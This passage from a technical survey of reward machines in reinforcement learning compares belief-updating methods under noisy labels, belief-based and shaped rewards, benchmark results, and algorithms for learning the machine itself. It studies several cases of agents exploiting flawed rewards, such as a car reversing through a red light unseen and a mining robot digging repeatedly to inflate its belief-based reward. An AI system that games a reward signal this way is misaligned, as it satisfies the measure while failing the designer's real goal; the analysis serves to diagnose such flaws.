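By the first theorem, any algorithm for POMDPs applies, such as a neural network with memory that takes in the whole history. Such an algorithm ignores the machine, though, whose rules the designer knows. Li and colleagues instead divide the agent into two parts. One computes a belief ũₜ over machine states from the labeller's outputs, and the other chooses actions with a policy π(a | hₜ, ũₜ). The ideal belief is

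Pr(uₜ | hₜ) = Σ Pr(uₜ | τ) Pr(τ | hₜ),

where the sum runs over every sequence τ of environment states and actions that could lie behind the history. Each sequence has one correct machine state, so Pr(uₜ | τ) is always 0 or 1. All the uncertainty is about which sequence occurred. Li and colleagues compare three ways of approximating this belief.

**Naive** treats each label as correct. The labeller returns a single label, and the recorded machine state ûₜ follows the ordinary transition function:

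ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

If the labeller produces probabilities, Naive first rounds them, usually counting a proposition as true if its probability is at least one half. Rounding removes small errors, so a labeller that gives *coffee* a probability of 0.01 on every empty square never causes a false advance. But it also discards real evidence. With the office sensor above, a report gives a probability of only 0.48, so Naive would never record a delivery.

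Rounding can also hide a likely violation. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that must cross an intersection to fetch a package and cross it again to get home, and that can see the traffic light only when driving forwards. Suppose the light is red 40% of the time. If the car reverses through, "not red" is the more likely label, so Naive records no violation, however often the car does it. After two such crossings at unrelated times, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that the agent therefore has an incentive to reverse through the intersection instead of waiting. The true training rewards would still penalise this, but in the later version of the task the penalty comes only when the car gets home, and by then the recorded machine state does not reflect the violation that caused it.

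**Independent belief updating (IBU)** keeps the probabilities. The labeller returns a distribution over labels, and the belief in each machine state u is the total probability of all the ways of getting there:

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ), summed over all u′ and σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

Here σ is a possible label and M(hₜ)(σ) is its probability. Parac and colleagues use the same update and compute a label's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions. For the car, IBU gives the right answer of 0.64, because the colour of the light at one crossing tells us almost nothing about its colour at another. The formula multiplies probabilities from different steps, which assumes that labels at different steps are independent.

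**Temporal dependency modelling (TDM)** skips the labels and uses a model that maps the whole history directly to a belief over machine states, ũₜ = M(hₜ). One way to build this model is to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, on histories paired with their true machine states. Another is to train a second model that takes a labeller's outputs and corrects for the connections between them.

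### Digging in the same place

IBU can overestimate progress when outcomes at different steps are connected. The mining robot digs at a square that it believes holds gold with probability 0.3, and IBU correctly sets the belief that the robot now has gold to 0.3. If the robot digs there again, IBU treats the second dig as an independent chance and raises the belief to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. But the square either holds gold or does not, so the digs all succeed or all fail, and the correct belief stays at 0.3.

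| Digs at the square | Naive | IBU | Correct belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

If the robot instead digs once at each of two squares, and the chances of gold are independent, 0.51 is correct. On this small grid, the error can easily be fixed by updating the belief only on the first dig at each square. Li and colleagues use this rule as their TDM model for the mine. The rule does not carry over to camera images or continuous positions, where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state but may see nearly the same thing many times.

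IBU can be wrong even when the labeller's probabilities are sensible. In another example from the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, a household robot has three chores in the kitchen, each of which is already done with probability 1/3. The robot cannot see which are done until it goes in, so outside the kitchen 1/3 is the best possible estimate at every step. But IBU computes a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that a given chore has been done within t steps. After ten steps that is 0.98 for each chore and 0.95 for all three, while the correct figure for all three is 1/27, or about 0.04. A robot that relied on IBU's belief would have little reason to enter the kitchen. Naive is also wrong, since it rounds every 1/3 down to "not done", but that error leads the robot to go in and check.

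Parac and colleagues point out the same flaw in their own method. If the agent stays on the square where the coffee sensor fired and the label repeats, IBU's belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. How far 0.96 is from the correct belief depends on why the sensor errs, and the table compares two possibilities.

| Readings on one square | IBU's belief in u₁ | Correct if every reading errs independently | Correct if a square always gives the same reading |
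| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one report | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| three reports | 0.96 | above 0.999 | 0.65 |
| one report, then silence | 0.65 | 0.02 | cannot happen |

If the errors are independent, three reports are strong evidence, and IBU's estimate is too cautious. IBU does worse in the last row, where a silent second reading cancels the first and brings the chance of coffee back to 2 in 108. IBU stays at 0.65 because it can move belief only along transitions, and the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀.

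### Why only TDM is consistent under partial observation

Li and colleagues formalise this last weakness. They call a method *consistent* if, with some ideal labeller, it produces exactly Pr(uₜ | hₜ) for every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state. The ideal labeller for Naive and IBU is then the labelling function itself, and both methods recover the true machine state with certainty.

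Under partial observation, only TDM remains consistent. The counterexample for Naive is again an environment with two equally likely hidden states and uninformative observations. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if a proposition A holds, and A holds only in the first hidden state. At every later step, the correct belief assigns probability one half to each machine state, but Naive always assigns probability 1 to one of them.

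For IBU, Li and colleagues change the observations so that each one reveals the hidden state with probability one half. Suppose the first observation reveals nothing and the second reveals the state in which A is false. The correct belief in u₁ is 0.5 after the first observation and 0 after the second, which shows that A was never true. No labeller can make IBU produce both numbers, because no transition leads out of u₁ and IBU therefore can't lower its belief in u₁ from 0.5.

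TDM meets the consistency condition almost by definition, because its model may return any function of the history and the correct belief is one such function. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a trained TDM model is accurate. Consistency also does not protect IBU from a poor labeller in a fully observed environment such as the gold mine. TDM needs training data with true machine states, and a model trained for one reward machine does not fit another, whereas a labeller for *coffee* and *office* works with any machine that uses those propositions. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare in the data for TDM to learn them well.

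### Using what is known about the labeller

*RM-VLM* takes a middle course. It needs no true machine states for each new task, but it uses estimates of how often the labeller errs and of which labels are plausible. For each pair of machine states u and u′ and each reported label L̃, it computes

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L), summed over all true labels L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′.

The first factor is the *label prior*, the probability of each true label when the machine is in u. The second comes from the labeller's true-positive and false-positive rates for each proposition, which the researchers estimate from labelled recordings. The new belief in u′ is the sum of ũₜ₋₁(u) · C(u, u′, L̃) over all u, divided by a constant so that the beliefs add up to 1.

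In the paper's example, the task is to reach a red object on the grid. The labeller detects a true proposition 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so *red* is never true alone. If the labeller reports only *red*, the belief in success rises to 0.06, because the square is most likely empty and the report false. If it reports *red* and *circle* together, the belief rises to 0.84. Naive would count both reports as success.

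The division by a constant also lets later labels correct an earlier belief. If a reported label is much more likely in u₀ than in u₁, the belief in u₁ falls, even without a transition back. The size of the drop depends on the prior, and there is no such drop if the prior gives both machine states the same labels. Extra machine states can also make the task harder to complete by mistake. If a drawer must be unlocked before it opens, *RM-VLM* gives "unlocked" its own machine state, so a single false report of an open drawer can no longer complete the task.

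The method still assumes that the labeller's errors at different steps are independent given the true labels. If a camera misreads the same scene in the same way twenty times, the method therefore treats those readings as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

### Rewards computed from the belief

Li and colleagues suggest learning without the true rewards as future work, but Parac and colleagues' agent already does this. Their algorithm trains the policy on a reward computed from the belief, and uses the supervisor's verdict on each episode only to end the episode and to check the machine.

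With an intended reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, they prove that the expected reward for a step under IBU is

[ũₜ₊₁(success) − ũₜ(success)] − [ũₜ₊₁(failure) − ũₜ(failure)].

Belief that enters a terminal state stays there, so any increase in that state's belief is the probability that the machine entered it on this step. If the belief in success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the belief in failure rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the agent's reward is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure.

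The mining robot could exploit this. Suppose it digs ten times at the square with a 0.3 chance of gold, then goes to the depot, which it recognises with certainty. The digs raise IBU's belief in u₁, "has gold", to 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. At the depot all of this belief moves to the success state, and the robot earns a reward of about 0.97. The nine extra digs leave its real chance of success at 0.3. Parac and colleagues end an episode once the belief in terminal states reaches one half, but this does not help here, because the inflated belief stays in u₁, which is not terminal, until the robot reaches the depot.

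Discounting limits the number of digs but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat them. If this is the only square within reach, k digs followed by the trip have a value proportional to γᵏ(1 − 0.7ᵏ). The best number of digs is four for γ = 0.9 and ten for γ = 0.99, whereas under the true reward it is always one.

The fault lies in the belief, not in rewarding changes to it. If the belief always equals Pr(uₜ | hₜ), the expected reward at each step equals the expected true reward, whatever the agent does, so every policy keeps its value. But the probabilities must also be right for the place where the agent trains. A belief of 0.6 may be accurate on average over many squares that look alike. If the robot trains in a single mine where its 0.6 square holds pyrite, however, a belief-based reward gives it 0.6 for that pyrite in every episode. Under the true reward, the robot would receive 0 each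 time and learn to dig elsewhere.

Parac and colleagues' short formula covers only machines that pay at the end. *RM-VLM* extends the idea to any reward machine, including loops. Let Gₜ be the total reward that the machine has truly paid by time t, and αₜ(u) the expected value of Gₜ if the machine is now in u. The method updates α along with the belief:

αₜ(u′) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u) C(u, u′, L̃) (αₜ₋₁(u) + δᵣ(u, u′)) / Σ ũₜ₋₁(u) C(u, u′, L̃),

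with both sums over u. The reward for the step is the change in the expected total, Σ ũₜ(u) αₜ(u) − Σ ũₜ₋₁(u) αₜ₋₁(u). When the belief is certain at every step, this is the machine's ordinary reward.

Because this belief can fall, the agent can lose reward that it should not have received. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for collecting coffee, and a doubtful label raises the belief in u₁ from 0 to 0.65. The agent receives 0.65. If later labels lower the belief to 0.10, it receives −0.55, for a total of 0.10. With IBU, it would have kept the 0.65.

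### Shaping over beliefs

Beliefs can drive guiding rewards as well. Parac and colleagues define the potential of a belief as the average potential of the machine states,

Φ̃(ũ) = Σ ũ(u) Φ(u),

and add γΦ̃(ũₜ₊₁) − Φ̃(ũₜ) to each step's reward. This looks very much like the belief-based reward, which is also a difference between two successive values. What separates them is the end of the episode. A shaping potential must return to 0 there, so that the agent pays back whatever an inflated belief has earned it. The belief-based reward keeps its final value, and this is why repeated digging pays.

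The designer has to set the whole potential to 0 when the episode really ends. Setting only the potential of the terminal machine states to 0 is not enough, because the agent may still assign some belief to u₁ at that point.

Parac and colleagues' potential, as they define it, does not do this. They set Φ(u) = |U| − d(u), where |U| is the number of machine states and d(u) is the smallest number of transitions from u to success. In their four-state coffee machine, success has a potential of 4 and failure has −∞, which they replace with a large finite number in practice. If that number were −100, a belief of 0.02 in failure would lower the potential by about 2, twice the reward for a delivery. Without a reset to 0 at the end, such terms can change which policy is best.

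The same definition also gives little guidance towards the coffee, because collecting it earns the same shaping reward as standing still. Their machine counts a label with both *coffee* and *office* as an immediate delivery, so u₀ and u₁ are each one transition from success and both have a potential of 3.

*RM-VLM* adds guidance between transitions. It first gives each machine state a value by value iteration on the machine, as in automated reward shaping but with a positive sign. With a discount of 0.9 per transition, the coffee machine has v(u₀) = 0.81 and v(u₁) = 0.9. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then estimates from the current image how close the agent is to triggering the next transition, as a number q between 0 and 1. For a transition from u to u′ with reward r, the potential is

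(1 − q) · v(u) + q · (r + γ v(u′)),

and the method takes the largest value over all transitions out of u, then averages over the belief. With γ = 0.99, the potential in u₀ rises from 0.81 to 0.89 as the agent approaches the coffee, so steps in the right direction earn more than steps away from it. For a transition that requires two propositions at once, q is the smaller of their two estimates. This can be too optimistic. An agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but it may be far from a red triangle.

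## Experiments with correct labels

If every label is correct, the agent always knows its machine state, so experiments only need to measure how much the machine helps it. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured this in four simulated domains, three of which recur in later papers. The labels come from the simulator's record of where the agent is or what it touches, so there is no detector that could mislabel events.

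All their learners, including the plain one, receive the machine state as well as the environment state. The comparisons therefore measure what counterfactual updates (CRM), sub-policies (HRM) and shaping add to learning, but not the value of the memory that the machine state provides.

### The two grid worlds

The first domain is the office grid, with four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. The agent moved to the next task after every episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained each method 60 times and plotted the median reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1.

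They chose this measure because discounted return exaggerates small delays. If the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM's takes 104, HRM gets 0.96 of the best policy's reward per step, but 0.66 of its discounted return with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8. Both measures use rewards from the same machine that trains the agent, so if the designer had forgotten *decoration*, a policy that broke a decoration on every trip could still score 1.

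CRM soon solved all four tasks optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM improved fastest at first but settled on worse policies, since its coffee option always takes the agent to the nearest station. When the agent trained only on delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did best, but by a smaller margin, because each step improved the policy for one task instead of four.

The second domain is a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, in which the agent gathers raw materials and makes things from them. To make a bridge, for example, it must get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. Over ten random maps with six runs each, the results were similar to those in the office, but the gap between plain Q-learning and the other two methods was much larger. The reward is sparser in this domain, and the paper calls Q-learning alone "hopeless".

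Shaping helped both Q-learning and CRM in the grids, but it made HRM worse in the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. One possible reason is that the shaping rewards do not cancel within an option, because the option ends when the machine changes state, and the potential is usually not 0 at that point. In the coffee task, if HRM adds the shaping rewards to the rewards that train its options, an option that gets coffee on step k is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ instead of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

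| What the coffee option does | Value without shaping | Value with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets coffee on step 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Gets coffee on step 10 | 0.387 | 0.939 |
| Breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never gets coffee | 0 | 0.9 |

The ranking is still right, but every difference is a tenth as large, so the agent needs much more accurate estimates to tell a good route from a bad one. A larger bonus r⁺ would widen the differences again. This fits the paper's remark that HRM with shaping slightly beat HRM without it for some choices of r⁺ and initial estimates.

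### Moving balls and a running robot

In the water world, coloured balls bounce around a box, and the agent is a ball that can accelerate in four directions. In each of the ten tasks, the agent must touch colours in a given order. In the hardest kind, it fails if it touches any colour out of turn. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so a neural network has to replace the table. CRM did best here too, both on all ten tasks together and on a single strict-order task.

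In the ten-task experiment, shaping made every method worse. The initial estimates may explain the difference from the grids. This shaping acts like lowering the initial estimates, which helps when they start too high, as they did in the grids, but not when they start near 0, as a network's usually do. Wiewiora's proof covers only tables, so for networks this explanation is plausible but unproven.

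QRM, the older version of CRM, performed about as well in the water world with much smaller networks. It used a separate network for each machine state, each with six layers of 64 units and about 20,000 weights between the hidden layers. CRM needed a single network with three layers of 1,024 units, and about 2.1 million weights between them, to match that performance. Toro Icarte and colleagues nevertheless prefer CRM because it is far easier to add to an existing algorithm.

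The last domain is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot in which the agent sets the force on each of six joints. In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and earns its main reward for each completed lap. By the end of training, the robot averaged about nine laps with CRM and about six with HRM over 20 runs. With HRM's options, the robot runs at full speed until it reaches a point, so it overshoots and has to brake before turning round. CRM learns a policy that accounts for the return trip, so the robot slows down before it reaches the point.

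The plain learner, an algorithm for continuous actions called DDPG, was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days. It always had a perfect record of its progress, but it never received the reward because random joint movements almost never complete a lap. With CRM, an agent that reaches one of the points also learns what reaching it would have been worth at another stage of the task.

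Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task, the run past five markers, to be ideal for HRM and hard for CRM. CRM has little to reuse in this task. HRM gets a bonus at every marker, and running at full speed is nearly the best way to cover each stretch. HRM reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. CRM finished in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably.

The two tasks are a fair test of the explanation because the ranking reverses when the task structure changes. They don't show how often each case occurs in practice, because the researchers chose every task in the study and each one breaks down into a few clear events.

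### What the extra updates cost

The table gives the average running time of each method for the whole training.

| Domain | Plain learner | CRM | HRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
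| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, markers | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

The added running time is greatest with many tasks, because both methods then create imagined experiences for every machine state of every task. In the ten-task Minecraft-like grid, CRM took about 38 times as long as plain Q-learning. The grid experiments ran on one processor core, while the other two domains ran on a graphics processor, which handles much of the extra work in parallel. With a single task, the difference in running time in those two domains is small or reversed.

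This trade is more worthwhile when steps are slow or cause wear, as on a real robot, where a few extra updates per step hardly matter. In a grid simulator, steps take almost no time, so running time matters as well as the number of steps.

### Later tests of the same idea

Counterfactual updates have performed well in newer experiments. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds icy patches to the office and a task that the agent can satisfy either by patrolling a corridor forever or by writing letters and then going back and forth between the tea and the workplace. Counterfactual updates ranked second to a combination of the same updates with a new reward scheme. An older method that used neither needed the most training.

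Other researchers have applied counterfactual updates to more than machine states. *About Time* (2025) studies machines with clocks, for tasks such as picking up a taxi passenger and dropping them off within time limits. After each step, the agent also learns from what would have happened with other clock readings and other delays. This alone raised returns significantly and shortened episodes. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with an explicit counter learned a counting task with counterfactual updates but failed with ordinary Q-learning. An agent with a stack also learned the task when it saw only the top item, but not when it saw the whole stack. More memory can make learning harder because the agent has more combinations to learn about.

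A model-based agent, which estimates the environment's transition probabilities and plans with them, can share experience more directly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) compares two such agents that know the reward machine. R-MaxRM needed 27,000 steps on average to succeed every time on the usual 12-by-9 office map, and 60,000 on a 12-by-12 map. QR-MaxRM learns the environment's transitions separately from how the reward works, so what it learns about a square applies in every machine state. It needed about 7,300 steps on the smaller map and 16,000 on the larger one.

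CRM is no longer the fastest method on every one of its original domains. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) introduces QCoRM, a method for tasks whose parts can come in any order. In the water world, QCoRM converged first, followed by CRM, HRM and QRM, with HRM again ending on a suboptimal policy. On HalfCheetah, QCoRM started more slowly than the CRM-based methods because it initially holds back some of its stored experience, and the small penalties at every step make all early experience useful in that domain.

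*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) proposes splitting a team's joint task so that each agent can learn separately, with its own reward machine as memory. An agent can then use knowledge of which events must precede or rule out others to cut short exploration that cannot succeed.

Counterfactual updates require that the stage of the task have no effect on how the environment behaves, which is true in all the standard domains. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where it is false. In its simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, after which they tend to improve. A step observed before the change is no evidence of what the same action would do after it,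 so counterfactual updates are valid only between automaton states with the same dynamics. The same restriction would apply to a delivery robot that slips more often when its hands are full.

### How much the memory itself is worth

In their work on signal temporal logic, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compare learning with and without the machine state. Their agent has to pick up a key and open a door in a grid it can only partly see. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm, five times with a reward machine and five times without, on grids of seven sizes. On the largest grid, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without.

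The averages hide an all-or-nothing pattern. The published rewards and episode lengths imply the following numbers of successful runs.

| Side of the grid | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the machine | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| PPO alone | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

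The machine clearly made training more reliable. The paper's claim that the machine's advantage grows with the size of the grid is less well supported, since PPO alone did as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest. The figures count only the environment's own reward for opening the door, so the machine's rewards did not inflate them. But the agent without the machine lacked both the record of progress and the rewards attached to the machine's transitions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

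*ARM-FM* (2025) has a similar design. Its agent, a deep Q-network with a reward machine, solved three long grid tasks. The same network without a machine made no progress on them, with or without a curiosity bonus. A language-model agent also failed, though a result from 2025 is weak evidence about current models. A foundation model generated the machines, so the experiment is not a clean test of correct labels either.

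A correct machine can also leave the agent stuck. In another experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole has to visit region A and then stay in region B. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some policies stayed near A and earned around 800 in total. The researchers then added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left side for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this addition, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. Unlike potential-based shaping, the second machine changes the task, and it works because the designers knew which behaviour to rule out.

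### Can a network learn the machine state by itself?

A policy with its own memory might not need a reward machine. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with hidden automata. One symbol appears at each step. The agent chooses it half the time, and otherwise it is drawn at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In one family of tasks, the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by k at the end.

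The table shows the success rate of a recurrent network trained with PPO, as a share of the best possible rate. The last column gives the change when the network was also trained to predict the true state, which is nearly the same as giving it the state.

| k | Reward only | Change from also teaching the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
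| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The network was large enough to represent the state in every case, so any difficulty came from the lack of a useful training signal. The reward provided one for small k but mostly did not for large k, where help with the state made a large difference.

Allchin found that the trained network failed more often on *permutation automata*, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. In these automata, the agent always needs to know the previous state to work out the next one. The network failed to recover the state in 86 of 103 random permutation automata, compared with 20 of 50 others. The reward machine for the coffee task is not a permutation automaton, because *coffee* leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁, but one that checks for an even number of visits to the office is. Most benchmark tasks for reward machines resemble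 the coffee task, so they may understate how much it helps to give the agent the machine state in tasks that involve counting.

On the task with k = 3, with sequences longer than those in training, the recurrent network reached 0.75 of the best possible success rate, while a transformer reached 0.49, about the same as random play. These were small networks trained from scratch, and the results depend on the training algorithm and budget.

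Allchin shaped the reward using the exact value of each state as the potential. The recurrent network then learned the state about as well as when it was trained on the state directly, at least for k = 3 and for a task of checking whether a count is even. Unlike the potentials of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this one depends on the environment's true probabilities and on the time left.

Memory and exploration are of little use without each other. The plain learner on HalfCheetah showed that memory alone is not enough. In the invisible-path task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, a bonus for visiting new places led all the networks to discover parts of the path, but only some could remember what they had found. The bonus raised RetNet's success rate from 16% to 56%. The rate of a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, rose only from 14% to 18%, and that of a network without memory fell from 6%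 to almost zero.

None of these agents received a machine state. One of the study's environments computes a perfect one, but only so that the researchers can check their analysis. In that task, the agent repeats a sequence of symbols backwards, and the machine state is the list of symbols it still has to repeat, so an agent that saw the state could read the answer from it.

The invisible path also shows that when the agent cannot see everything, a reward machine can produce the right reward at every step and still leave out most of the memory that a good policy needs. The reward there is 1 for reaching the goal, which the agent can see, and a machine with a single state computes it perfectly. But that state contains nothing about the path, which the agent has to remember to reach the goal. In the office, the stage of the task is all the agent needs to remember, because it sees its own square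 and the layout never changes.

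## Experiments in which the machine itself is learned

The experiments so far gave the agent a finished machine. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) call this unrealistic in many practical situations because the structure of a task is often implicit. If the labels are correct and the agent sees the reward for each step, it can try to learn the machine from experience.

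When the machine is learned, the rewards come from the environment, and the machine is only the agent's model of them. A mistake in the machine doesn't change the goal, but it can corrupt the agent's memory of its progress and any counterfactual updates or shaping rewards that rely on the machine.

### Guess, act and correct

Most methods follow a loop like that of Xu and colleagues' algorithm, JIRP:

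1. Guess a machine, such as one with a single state that always gives a reward of 0.
2. Play an episode and learn from it with QRM, using the environment's reward for the real machine state and the guessed machine's rewards for the others. Record the label trace and the real rewards.
3. If the guessed machine gives different rewards for that trace, store the trace as a counterexample.
4. Find the smallest machine that gives the right rewards for every counterexample, and continue with that one.

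In the coffee task, suppose every episode starts at square (4, 6) and three traces arrive in this order.

| Trace | Rewards | Smallest machine that fits all traces so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| { }, {*coffee*}, { }, { }, {*office*} | 1 at the end | One state, with a reward of 1 on *office* |
| { }, { }, {*office*} | all 0 | Two states, in one of two arrangements |
| { }, { }, { }, { }, { }, {*office*} | all 0 | Two states, with *coffee* moving u₀ to u₁ |

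The second trace rules out every machine with one state, but two different machines with two states fit the first two traces. One is the intended machine. In the other, each empty label switches the machine between its two states, and reaching the office earns a reward only after an odd number of empty labels. The first trace has three empty labels and the second has two, so this machine fits both. Both machines are equally small, so the algorithm may return either.

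The third trace has five empty labels and no reward, which rules out the absurd machine. But the agent can only produce such a trace by bumping into a wall. If it never bumps into one, every walk from (4, 6) to the office takes an even number of moves, so a walk without coffee has an even number of empty labels before the office.

None of the three traces contains *decoration*, so the machine could respond to that label in any way and still fit them. If breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, more traces won't determine the response, because a machine that ignores decorations also predicts a reward of 0.

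### The smallest machine that explains the rewards

No known algorithm is fast in every case at finding the smallest machine that fits a set of traces, because deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits them is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues describe how to write this question as a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a machine exists. A SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, tries k = 1, then 2, and so on until it finds a solution.

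They prove that JIRP with this exact search eventually finds a machine that gives the right reward for every label sequence the environment can produce, and then an optimal policy. The proof requires episodes of at least

2^(|S|+1) · (|U| + 1) − 1

steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| the number of states in the true machine. For an office with 108 squares, that is more than 10³³ steps. The office experiments used episodes of 1,000.

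In their experiments, Xu and colleagues also replaced the exact search with a faster heuristic. It builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the stored traces, then merges states as long as the result fits those traces. The guarantee does not cover this version, but they report that it usually reached optimal policies. The table gives their results from ten runs in each domain.

| Domain | JIRP became optimal within | Baselines |
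| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving car | 100,000 steps | near 0 for up to 2 million steps |
| Office, four tasks | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

The baselines were a hierarchical method and Q-learning with an extra bit for each proposition, which records whether it has ever been true. The Q-learning baseline is weak in the car task, where the car must stop for exactly one step at each intersection on an ordinary road and never stop on a priority road. After the first stop, the bit for stopping stays on, so the agent can't tell whether it has already stopped at the current intersection. The paper doesn't compare its method with an agent that knows the true machine, so the results don't show how much extra experience is needed to find the machine.

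ISA (induction of subgoal automata), introduced by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues in 2020, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for short logical rules that account for a set of examples. Parac and colleagues build on ISA. They sort the traces into successes, dead ends and incomplete traces, and require the machine to finish in the accepting state, the rejecting state or neither, respectively. This solves the problem with the decoration, because a trace that ends in a breakage is a dead end, so a machine that ignores *decoration* no longer fits the traces.

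The search also favors short rules. JIRP treats {*coffee*} and {*coffee*, *mail*} as unrelated inputs and needs examples of both. A rule whose only condition is *coffee* covers both inputs, which reduces the experience needed if the mail is irrelevant but causes an error if it isn't. Parac and colleagues extend the method to noisy labels by allowing the rules to leave some traces unexplained, with a penalty for doing so.

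### Asking for the missing trace

JIRP can revise its hypothesized machine only after the agent happens to produce a trace that contradicts it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, instead uses two kinds of query to get the information it needs. One returns the output for a given sequence, and the other checks whether a proposed machine is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

L* treats two histories as the same state until some continuation distinguishes them. In the coffee task, it could query the reward for {*office*} after { } and after { }, {*coffee*}, { }. The rewards are 0 and 1, so the two histories need different states. It could also directly query five empty labels followed by {*office*}, without waiting for the agent to produce the empty labels by walking into a wall.

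Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) point out in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* that this assumes an oracle that can answer the questions. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to find the answers by acting. It cannot test *coffee* followed immediately by *office*, for example, because the coffee stations are not next to the office. It also cannot confirm that a machine is correct, however many episodes it plays without a contradiction.

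Researchers have adapted L* to agents that know the environment's transition probabilities, agents that have expert demonstrations, and agents that have neither. These methods can sometimes steer exploration to look for mistakes in the current machine.

### When the rewards are noisy

Exact matching fails if the same label trace can earn different rewards. For example, if a delivery earns 0.97 in one episode and 1.04 in another with the same trace, no ordinary reward machine fits both. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), which Corazza, Gavran and Neider first published in 2022, replaces the fixed reward on each transition with a random one.

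The paper proves that two such machines have the same optimal policy if they agree on the expected rewards. Q-values depend only on the average rewards, so the agent doesn't need to learn how the rewards vary around them. The result covers noise in the rewards but not in the labels, since a false label can still send the machine to the wrong state.

### A machine that remembers what the agent cannot see

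If the agent can't see everything, the smallest machine that explains the rewards may be useless as memory, as in the invisible-path task. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three rooms joined by a hallway. A button in the first room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two, chosen at random. The agent sees only the room it is in and earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie.

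A machine with one state explains every reward, but an agent that has found one room empty and returned to the hallway needs to remember that the cookie is in the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that helps predict what the agent will see next. They call a machine *perfect* if

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

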